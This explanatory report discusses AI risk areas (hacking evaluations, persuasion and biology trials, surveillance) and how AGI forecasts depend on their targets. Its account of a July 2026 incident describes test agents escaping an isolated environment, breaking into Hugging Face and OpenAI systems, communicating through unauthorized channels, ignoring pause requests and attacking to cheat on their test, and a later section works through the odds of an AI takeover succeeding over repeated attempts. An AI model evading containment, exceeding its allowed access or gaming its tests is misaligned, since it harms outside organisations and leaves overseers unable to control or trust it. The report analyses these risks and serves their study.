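AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended. The model starts with access to the network and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. By the same arithmetic, if defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, the newer model would finish about 12% of its attempts instead of 60%. AISI says its results don't show whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

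In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these controls, communicated through unauthorized channels, and also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere.

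The damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models, datasets or software, according to *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests. Recorded Future adds that most of the techniques were familiar from attacks by people.

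The agents were very skilled but had very poor judgement, which made them more dangerous. Most of them already had the correct answer to their test problem, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the test also checked how they had found it. The attacks did not improve their scores. The agents also disrupted each other's work and adopted goals from one another too readily. A sensible employee would probably have stopped and asked for advice.

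Other developers have had similar problems. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the incident and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Meta and others also reported possible cases. But the cases may partly share a cause, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same startup, which may have accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet.

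Attacks that AI carries out alone may not be the most urgent problem. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* argues that AI is mainly making existing attack methods faster, cheaper and easier to use, and that defenders who concentrate on exotic threats may prepare for the wrong ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Scaling Intelligence* cites a 38% rise in intrusions linked to China in 2025, a pace it considers impractical without AI, but notes that defenders are benefiting from AI too.

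AI can therefore already do serious harm to poorly defended systems. A permanent change in computer security is also plausible, because OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution would be much harder. Attackers would have to keep essential services disabled for years despite efforts to repair them, and neither the simulations nor the incidents come close to testing whether they could.

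### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with either an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion compared with a chat about something unrelated. It also includes two later experiments that used the same method.

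| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the issues, were paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they also practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations.

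The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI had produced a superhuman result without being better than humans at every part of the task.

The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when their partner's claims were false. An AI that is bad at distinguishing truth from invention could therefore still persuade people, although the same weakness would make it useless as a scientist.

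AI also persuaded people to give more money to charity. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was too small to detect, as were all effects on donations after four and a half months. If a campaign held one such AI conversation with a tenth of the electorate, average opinion would differ by only about 0.2 points months later. That could matter in a very close vote, but a campaign would have to repeat the conversations to have a larger effect, and most voters, unlike the study's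 participants, wouldn't be paid to spend 14 minutes discussing policy.

Persuasive AI could do serious harm by helping fraudsters or deciding a close election. Politics could change permanently if people come to rely on a few companies' chatbots for political information. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that those companies could decide which positions their models will argue for, and so gain influence even if everyone has equal access. The experiments don't show that anyone could transform society through persuasion alone, since they measured small changes of opinion on ten issues.

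### Biology

Deliberately causing an epidemic would take both knowledge and practical skill. AI might supply the knowledge, so the danger depends largely on how much its advice helps someone in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the best language models of mid-2025 with some safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that represented steps in making a virus.

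Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy sample looks like.

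The trial can't rule out an important effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these success rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6.

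The trial could also overstate or understate the danger. It supplied a laboratory and materials and tested the steps separately, which made the work easier than it would be in real life. But the participants were novices using models that are now old. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

A later study of the participants' conversations suggests that newer models could help more. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models had often given wrong advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. The obvious explanation for the trial's result was that written advice can't replace practical experience. If wrong advice also contributed, part of the barrier will disappear as models improve.

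AI makes a much larger difference to work done on a computer. In an experiment reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not making full use of them.

In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection published a trial in which a few novices used AI models to plan work on a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither its own model nor a rival model offered material help, but says the study is not statistically significant. The trial is therefore weak evidence that newer models are safe.

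It may also be more important to study experts than novices. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can help experts test far more designs. Experts can recognise bad advice and already have the practical skills, so an AI could help them without having either ability itself.

None of these studies shows that AI has helped anyone cause an epidemic. A Forecasting Research Institute survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, gives a rough idea of how large an effect would be alarming. Forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Hong and colleagues' estimate for mid-2025 models is well below fivefold.

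Biology still has the most extreme possible outcome of the four areas. An ordinary epidemic would do serious harm, and lasting controls on biological research might permanently change one sector. An epidemic would have to be far worse than the Black Death to match the industrial revolution, which had much larger effects on the measures of human well-being that Open Philanthropy charted. A disease that killed most of humanity would meet the standard, but trials of beginners' laboratory skills provide almost no evidence about how likely such a disease is.

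### Surveillance and military use

Microphones, cameras and phones can already collect more information than any police force can examine. A government that wants to watch everyone therefore needs a cheap way to interpret that information, and an AI system that can do little else may provide one.

Suppose people in a country send 500 million messages a day and an officer can read 2,000. The government would need 250,000 officers to read everything. A model that could read 1,000 messages for one cent would do the same work for $5,000 a day. The figures are invented, but they show why lowering the cost of reading could matter more than improving its quality.

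Errors would still be a problem. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of ten million are organising protests, and a model correctly identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would find 900 organisers and wrongly flag almost 100,000 other people. Such a list would be almost useless to a court that required proof. The system could still be very powerful in a dictatorship, where the ruler could use the list to decide whom to question, or might not care that most of the people on it were innocent.

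Public evidence is much weaker here than in the other areas, because armies and secret services rarely publish controlled tests of what they use. Cheap analysis can probably cause serious harm, since governments have used much cruder tools to imprison opponents. It could also permanently change how some countries are governed if it stopped opponents from organising in private. The case for a change on the scale of the industrial revolution depends on this kind of government spreading or lasting for generations.

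Military AI can also be narrow. A system that finds targets in photographs or steers a group of drones doesn't need to understand diplomacy. But its enemies will look for its mistakes, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo, and an error they can trigger repeatedly could be fatal.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a lead in AI would let one country dominate the rest. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly, and that how well a country uses AI matters more than who invents it. This is a strong argument that a small technical lead would not bring permanent dominance. But such a lead might still decide a single war, which could be over before the other side caught up.

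### Why capability is not the same as power

Kapoor and Narayanan object more broadly to the idea that strong abilities are dangerous in themselves. They define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the surroundings. Capability is a property of the AI system, but the system's power depends on what people let it do. A model might be able to run a power station and still be harmless because nobody has connected it to one.

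Kapoor and Narayanan think people can control even very capable AI by limiting its access and supervising its work. They think businesses already have strong reasons to do this, because unsupervised AI makes expensive mistakes, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons where necessary. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues for this approach in more detail and recommends resilience, which is society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them.

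Much of the evidence fits this view. The AI that finished AISI's simulation faced no defenders, and the most persuasive AI still has to reach people who are willing to talk to it. After the July incident, OpenAI isolated the model that was mainly responsible, delayed training and tightened its security. Defenders can also use AI. The Wall Street Journal opinion article *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) describes how Anthropic used AI to detect and stop a spying campaign that also relied on AI. Governments are building defences in biology as well. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up a laboratory with £100 million of public money to help prevent the use of AI for biological weapons.

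But the Hugging Face incident also shows a weakness in the argument. OpenAI had decided not to give most of the agents internet access, but they got it anyway. The ability to break through computer security can give an AI power, because it lets the AI remove limits people have placed on it. Persuasion may also give an AI power. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong goals could use persuasion on the people responsible for checking it.

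Supervision also failed for weeks. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the unauthorised communication in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security problem in early July didn't know how important it was. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the agents soon found another way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had made it public.

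Rules that limit AI can also weaken defenders. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face had to use Chinese models to defend itself because the government had required developers of the leading American models to restrict those models' cybersecurity abilities.

Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that all of this was avoidable. OpenAI chose to run the tests with reduced safeguards, and better separation or faster monitoring might have prevented the attack. This is a good argument against the view that capable AI must escape, but it doesn't show that companies will take enough care, especially when they are competing and don't know what a new model can do until they test it. A capable AI need not be powerful, but keeping power from it takes work, which gets harder as AI becomes better at breaking through barriers.

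### Takeover by AI below human level

An AI that tried to take over a country by itself would have to escape supervision, control enough computers to keep running, obtain money or other resources, and withstand efforts to stop it. The July incident is evidence about only the first of these. The agents were trying to get answers to a test, not to take control of anything, and OpenAI began shutting down the tests on the day its monitoring raised the alarm.

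A takeover might succeed even after one attempt fails, because AI companies run many copies of their models. Suppose a takeover had five stages and an AI had a 60% chance of getting through each. A single attempt would succeed about 8% of the time, but at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 55% of the time. In practice, defenders could learn from the first attempt and make the others harder, but only if they noticed it and understood what had happened, which OpenAI failed to do in early July.

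The incident doesn't show whether AI with such poor judgement could follow a plan for months against people trying to stop it. The agents divided up work and shared discoveries, so they could make up for some of each other's limits, but they also ignored requests to pause and wasted days on a mistaken belief. Better judgement would make a takeover easier, but it might also make accidents like this one less common.

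A takeover by people using AI would require fewer abilities from the AI than a takeover by the AI itself, since the people could supply the plan and the judgement. Rulers have needed officials and informers, who could protect victims by refusing to cooperate or by warning them. AI that reliably did the work of these officials and informers would remove some of that protection, even if it could do little else. Rulers would still need soldiers and police to enforce their decisions, unless machines could do that work too.

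## What the choice of target does to forecasts

A machine that can break into computer networks may arrive decades before one that can do every human job. A prediction such as "advanced AI by 2035" is therefore hard to use unless the forecaster specifies exactly which machine or event they mean. Many published forecasts that seem to contradict each other have different targets.

### Published forecasts and their targets

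Some of the best-known forecasts come from groups. AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveys people who present work at leading AI conferences, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports its 2023 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute published its expert panel's latest answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast, and the Metaculus figures below come from its list of questions in July 2026.

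Other forecasts come from individuals. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gives his own forecast in *Broad timelines* (2026), along with those of Dwarkesh Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Barnett's forecast comes from Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023).

The table gives each forecast's median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

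| Forecaster | Target | Made in | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI": one system that passes a simple Turing test, does well on a school mathematics exam and a test of ambiguous sentences, and masters an old video game | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Early 2026 | 2030 |
| Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2025 | 2032 |
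| Metaculus | "General AI": one system that passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on exams in many subjects and on programming problems | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | March 2026 | 2038 |
| Barnett | World output or energy use more than 30% above its previous yearly peak, or fewer than one billion people alive | May 2023 | 2045 |
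| AI Impacts | Machines that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2023 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2023 | 2116 |

The two dates from AI Impacts are 69 years apart, although they come from the same survey. Separate groups of respondents answered the two questions, and both questions concern what machines could do, regardless of whether employers would use them. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The gap therefore can't come from a real difference between the targets. Perhaps "tasks" made people think of transcribing a recording,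 while "occupations" made them think of surgeons and judges. A later AI Impacts survey gave an earlier date for every task, 2042, a small change compared with the effect of the wording.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and their median date of 2050 applies only if it does. That implies a roughly 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so their overall median must be later.

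### Differences in target and differences in belief

When two people answer the same question differently, they probably disagree about AI progress. Ord reports that a few years ago Kokotajlo's median for AI able to do 99% of remote jobs was 2027, while Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, expects remote work to be fully automated in 2045. The last 1% of jobs may explain some of the 18-year gap, but most of it must come from different beliefs about AI progress.

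Forecasts for the same question also change over time. Over five years, the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers' estimates of the time until machines could do every task fell by about 30%.

The gap of about four years between the two Metaculus forecasts is more likely to come from their different targets, because roughly the same number of people answered each question. The question with the later forecast requires a system to assemble a model car, and robots have improved more slowly than chatbots.

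Some targets also include others. The AI Futures Project makes separate forecasts for several milestones, including the automated coder. AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks could do all the coding at an AI company, so a consistent forecaster can't expect such AI to arrive before the automated coder.

Forecasters also differ on whether to allow for delays. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview by 80,000 Hours, Ord complains that many people forecast when companies *could* build a system, although for most purposes what matters is when they *will*. If governments banned the technology, someone who had predicted it for 2035 could still claim to have been right about what was possible. Barnett gives both kinds of forecast. In 2023 he thought transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years if there were no major regulation, war or other disruption.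 After allowing for delays and for errors in his model, he put his median at about 20 years.

A small probability of early arrival doesn't imply an early median. Someone could accept Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years and still expect it to take until 2070. Ord gives a 20% chance that it will arrive within five years, but his median is 2038.

### Forecasts based on the brain

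One way to forecast human-level AI is to estimate how much computation the brain does and when machines will match it. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations per second and, based on the falling cost of computing, predicted human-level AI in 2029.

Ajeya Cotra developed a much more detailed version for Open Philanthropy in 2020, known as the biological anchors report. Her method had five steps:

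1. Estimate how much computation the brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, had put it at about 10^15 FLOP per second, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much to run.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train the model. A person's brain does about 10^24 FLOP in the first 30 years of life, which is the lowest anchor. The highest, about 10^41 FLOP, is based on all the computation that animals' nervous systems did during evolution. Other anchors used the size of the human genome and the way training costs grow with the size of a neural network.
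3. Give each anchor a probability. The ones based on neural networks received 65% in total, and the lifetime anchor only 5%.
4. Project how quickly computing would become cheaper, how quickly algorithms would improve, and how much companies would spend.
5. Find the year when a company could afford enough computation to train the model. The median was about 2050.

The anchors cover such a wide range that the choice between them can change the forecast by decades. If the amount of computation a company could afford grew tenfold every two years, the company could afford the highest anchor 34 years after the lowest.

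The largest AI training runs passed 10^24 FLOP in about 2023 without producing human-level AI, so a brain's lifetime of computation is not enough with current algorithms. This is consistent with the low probability that Cotra gave this anchor. But algorithms seem to have improved faster than she assumed. She expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, while Epoch AI cites an estimate of about nine months for image recognition, though progress on one task may overstate progress in general. In 2022 Cotra brought her median forecast forward to 2040.

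Although Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, she imagined a system that could do nearly everything a professional can do remotely, so her date is closer to a forecast of human-level AI for remote work. If a narrower system could transform the world, it might need much less computation.

### Erdil's defence of using the brain

Erdil (2025) defends this kind of reasoning in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an Epoch AI newsletter. He agrees that extrapolating past results is often better for tasks AI can already do to some extent. But he argues that it is little help in forecasting tasks AI can't do at all, which he expects to produce most of the future economic gains.

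Erdil's example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of work that language models could affect, assumed that automating 23% of this would be worth the cost, and estimated a saving of about 15% on each automated task. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for a slightly better version of the same models. However, a 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

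For tasks AI can't yet do, Erdil uses the brain as proof that a machine with enough of four things could do them:

- about 10^15 FLOP per second while it is working
- about 10^24 FLOP for training
- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime
- a good enough learning algorithm, which would take far less than 10^45 FLOP to find by a search like evolution

He thinks AI companies already have the first three for most tasks but still lack the algorithm. To estimate when they will find it, he assumes that each tenfold increase in the total computation used in the search is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If companies had used 10^30 FLOP by 2025, 15 tenfold increases remain before 10^45. He expects three of them by 2030, which gives a 20% chance (3/15). He halves this to 10% to allow for mistakes in the model, but thinks the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly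 higher, because engineers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The brain is good evidence that no law of nature prevents a machine from doing these tasks, but much weaker evidence about when one will do them, since nothing shows that each tenfold increase in compute is equally likely to succeed. Replacing 10^45 with Cotra's highest anchor of 10^41 would raise the chance from 20% to 27% without any new information about AI.

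Erdil also expects AI to reach human level sooner at scientific reasoning than at seeing and moving, in line with Moravec's paradox. If he is right, some of the abilities most useful for a transformation could arrive before the last ones needed for human-level AI.

### Time horizons

To measure what AI can do, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes people two hours.

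METR fits a curve that shows how success falls as tasks get longer. A simple version is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 1. The same model then has an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, so an employer who needs very reliable work can delegate only much shorter tasks than the 50% horizon suggests.

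METR uses a 50% success rate because its statistics are most precise near the middle of the curve. According to Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, METR's rule of thumb for tasks at this horizon is that a model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. More attempts can help only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

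Wiblin reports that the 50% horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. The next table starts from the example above and shows how long the horizon would take to reach two possible requirements for AGI if it kept doubling every four months.

| Required task length | At 50% success | At 80% success | At 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (170 hours) | 14 months | 22 months | 40 months |
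| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 36 months | 54 months |

The dates differ by more than three years even though the rate of progress is the same in every case. They also depend on which people the AI is compared with. METR's workers see each program for the first time, and Wiblin thinks someone familiar with it might sometimes finish in a tenth of the time. Using workers who know the program as the baseline could make the horizon ten times shorter and delay each date by 13 months.

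Ord argues that even a perfect extrapolation of the trend would not give a date for AGI, because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to it. The tasks are also unusually clear, and the best models have already reached the limit of what METR can measure well. Time horizons are therefore useful for tracking progress in software, but much less useful for predicting when AI will be able to manage a hospital.

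### Barnett's proposal to forecast automation

Barnett thinks forecasters should ask when AI will widely automate work rather than when AGI will arrive. He argues that definitions of AGI often leave the human baseline unclear, and that many narrow programs might change the world before one very general system exists.

In Epoch AI's framework, transformative AI arrives in the first year that meets at least one of the three conditions in the table of forecasts. Output has to exceed its previous peak by 30%, so a recovery from a deep recession wouldn't count. The energy condition covers a transformation that economic statistics miss, and the population condition covers a catastrophe.

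Anyone with the right statistics could check these conditions, but they don't correspond closely to a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. If output grew by 5% a year for 50 years, it would rise more than elevenfold without meeting the condition of 30% growth in a single year. The condition on population has the opposite problem, because a nuclear war unrelated to AI could meet it.

Barnett still uses people to estimate when machines will be able to automate work. He assumes that if nobody can distinguish an AI's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the AI must be at least as competent as they are. How much text a judge needs to tell the difference depends on how well the model predicts human writing:

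N ≈ ln(R) / d

N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that an ideal judge needs on average, R is the odds at which the judge is confident, and d is the average evidence per token that the text came from the model. For odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about 4,600 tokens if d is 0.001, and ten times as many if d falls to 0.0001. Human judges would need more. Barnett uses past results on how d falls with more training computation to estimate how much a model would need to pass as human for the length of a scientific paper. He estimates less than about 10^35 FLOP with the algorithms of 2022.

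He treats this as an upper limit, because a machine might be able to automate work without imitating people. The method is therefore more useful for estimating when AI could replace scientists and other professionals than for estimating when a narrower system could cause a transformation.

Barnett also estimated how many workers AI could replace if the right software suddenly appeared. In 2023 the world had at most about $75 billion worth of AI chips, or 2.5 million chips at $30,000 each. Together they could do about 10^22 FLOP per second. At 10^15 FLOP per second per brain, that is equivalent to ten million human workers, compared with a human workforce of about three billion. If computing capacity has tripled each year, as Wiblin reports, the number would have reached about 270 million by 2026. A chip shortage could therefore delay a broad economic transformation even after human-level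 AI existed, but it would matter less to a transformation that needed only a few million expert researchers.

### How quickly machines cross the human range

Some people expect AI to improve very quickly from the level of a weak human performer to beyond that of the best. They argue that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the difference between an ordinary thinker and a brilliant one is small compared with the progress machines need to reach the ordinary level. If this is true of every ability, AI could pass through the whole human range before most institutions noticed.

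The time machines have taken to cross the human range varies by task. Chess took four decades, and AI Impacts found that Go took about three. In recognising objects in photographs, machines went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in only about three years. Part of the difference comes from how AI Impacts defined the human range for each task, since the gap between an untrained and a trained person is narrower than the gap between a chess beginner and a world champion.

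Recent progress has been faster. Ord reports that models went from a few per cent on AIME, the school mathematics competition, in late 2024 to nearly full marks by the end of 2025. Wiblin describes similar progress on GDPval, an OpenAI test of well-defined computer tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025 the best models did better than human professionals about 40% of the time. By mid-2026, AI graders preferred the human's work to that of Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time, though human graders might have judged the model more harshly.

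Progress has been much less impressive on work without clear instructions. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine, profits rose from very little to several thousand dollars within a year, but the designers think a good human player would finish with over $60,000. The company Andon Labs also put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

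Many cafés run by people fail too, so the losses alone don't show that the AI is a worse manager. But it made mistakes that a competent manager would rarely make. Wiblin says no test yet shows whether the gap between clear and messy work is growing or shrinking.

### How long the interval could be

Even very fast progress in each ability doesn't guarantee that human-level AI will follow soon after AI's first major successes. Suppose machines take two years to go from beginner to expert at any skill, but start improving at the last skill ten years after the first. They would take 12 years to become expert at all of them. As in the earlier example with ten abilities, the gap between transformative and human-level AI depends mostly on when machines master the last ability and whether the transformation needs it.

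In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord says people once expected an AI that could prove new mathematical results to be able to run a café too. He says the gap between these abilities exists partly because companies rely on training models with answers that a computer can check. A model that learned to run cafés by the same trial and error might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first.

This could keep AI below human level for a long time while it became extremely good at mathematics and programming. But Wiblin points out that practice at clear tasks might also improve performance on messy ones, and that companies could pay people to grade work that computers can't check. He has seen estimates that such grading might only double the cost of a training run. If either approach works well, the abilities that were slowest to improve could catch up quickly.

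Partial automation could shorten the interval too. Epoch AI cites a model by Tom Davidson in which AI can do all work by about 2040. Without the extra progress that comes from automating some work earlier, AI reaches that point in 2053. The 13-year difference depends on the model's assumptions.

The transformation could also come after human-level AI. Ord compares a newly trained superintelligent system to a brilliant graduate. It might be the best applicant for any entry-level job and still not know enough about a company's culture, or have enough of its colleagues' trust, to run the company. He guesses that it might take from six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job. Thousands of copies could share what they learned, but they would still have to wait for events such as a financial crisis to happen before they could learn from them.

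In *Broad timelines*, Ord argues that the right response to so much uncertainty is to take a wide range of dates seriously. One reason is that well-informed experts still disagree, so someone with a narrow range has to assume that most of them are wrong. Another is that many of the experts have wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI soon, gave a 10% chance that AI would not match top experts until after 2050. Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three to 100 years.

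Wiblin replies that forecasters may consider the later part of such a range less carefully than the earlier part. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to dates after 2050 might be thinking of a technical obstacle, a treaty or a war, and each would call for different preparations. This is a good reason to ask forecasters what would cause a late arrival, but it doesn't justify ignoring the possibility.

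The published medians can't show how many years will separate transformative AI from human-level AI. Ord's date for transformative AI is nine years before AI Impacts' date for machines that can do every task, but this compares one person's beliefs in 2026 with a group's beliefs in 2023. Even a single forecaster's medians can mislead. Suppose a forecaster thinks two scenarios are equally likely. In one, transformative AI arrives in 2030 and human-level AI in 2040, and in the other the dates are reversed. Each milestone is then equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2040, so the two medians are the same, although both scenarios put the milestones ten years apart.

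The evidence is consistent with an interval of a few months or a few decades, in either order.

### What a good forecasting question would specify

A good forecasting question about AI's ability would specify the tasks, the human baseline, the reliability, the cost and amount of human help allowed, and whether several systems can meet the target together. A good question about transformation would state how large the change must be, how quickly it must happen, and whether AI must have caused it. Both need a procedure for settling disputes, because people already disagree about whether AGI exists.

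Making a question more precise can make it less relevant. A commenter on *Broad timelines* objected that Ord's target is too vague, since people might argue for years about whether an AI could take over the world. Ord replied that a precise target can direct attention to the wrong details. To predict when AI will be able to do 99% of remote jobs, a forecaster has to consider whether the law requires a human for more than 1% of them, but this makes little difference to how dangerous or useful the AI is. It may therefore be better to ask several precise questions and say how each relates to the decision at hand.

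For example, forecasters could estimate when AI will be able to do 95% of the tasks in a fixed sample of jobs as reliably and cheaply as the people who do them now. They could also estimate when world output per person will first be three times what it was 20 years earlier. That requires average growth of about 5.6% a year, which the world as a whole has never sustained for so long. This measure would count a steady transformation that Barnett's condition of 30% growth in one year would miss. It would not count AI that has made a transformation inevitable but not yet caused it, so that would need a separate question.

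The same people should answer all of these questions, giving probabilities for a range of years and separate estimates for a world with no deliberate delays. They should also directly estimate the probability that transformation will come first and the probability that more than five years will separate the two milestones.

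## Planning for risk without a human-level threshold

A plan that starts when AI reaches human level will be too late if the risks it addresses arrive earlier. Nobody knows whether transformative AI or human-level AI will come first, so it is safer to tie each precaution to the ability that makes it necessary. For example, a hospital needs better computer security once AI can break into its network, whether or not that AI can match humans at other tasks.

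Karnofsky (2024) describes a common form of this approach, the if-then commitment. A company or government promises to have particular protections in place if a model has a particular capability, and to delay the model's release if necessary. Someone still has to choose which capabilities trigger the protections, and the best choice depends partly on which effects of AI come first.

### Three paths to advanced AI

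Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world could prepare for advanced AI. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* argues that early changes affect who has power, what people think about AI and which tools they have when later problems arrive. It compares three hypothetical paths, the last of which is named after epistemics, or how people form beliefs.

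| Path | What happens | What is worth doing now |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough leads rapidly to superintelligent agents, possibly outside human control | Prepare to automate safety research and, perhaps, to coordinate a slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI speeds up growth and research in many fields while many people lose their jobs. The intelligence explosion comes later | Learn to direct huge amounts of automated work to good ends, and plan for governments that can't keep up |
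| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, before it can do very large tasks alone | Lay the groundwork for ambitious coordination, and guard against AI that misleads people |

Suppose a government has to decide whether a company may train a superintelligent system. On the silent path, officials have roughly today's institutions and tools, and very little warning. In a turbocharged economy, they have years of experience with AI agents, but they may also face mass unemployment and companies that have become more powerful than the government. If AI transformed epistemics first, they might have far better forecasts than anyone has now, or they might depend on AI advisers that mislead them.

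The silent path is the only one on which the world changes little before AGI. On the other two, a transformation could begin earlier, although a turbocharged economy would already use agents close to human level.

Forethought thinks people can influence the order in which technologies arrive, for example by investing more in some than in others. It would like tools for forecasting and coordination to arrive early because they could help with everything that follows. This is a reasonable aim, but the same progress may also produce better propaganda. Forethought recognises this danger and wants ways to measure which tools people can trust.

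Forethought also argues that people today should pay special attention to the earliest changes, because nobody else can prepare for them. People who deal with later changes will know more and may have huge amounts of AI labour to help. But some preparations take so long that they have to start early even if nobody needs them until late, so Forethought doesn't recommend always working on whatever comes first.

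### The case for concentrating on AGI

Someone could accept all of this and still concentrate on AGI. Progress might be so fast that companies don't have time to develop and spread other transformative uses of AI before AGI arrives. Work on that scenario might also achieve more, because few others would be preparing for it and the stakes would be extremely high. It would also be easier to plan for, because the world would still look familiar when the crisis came.

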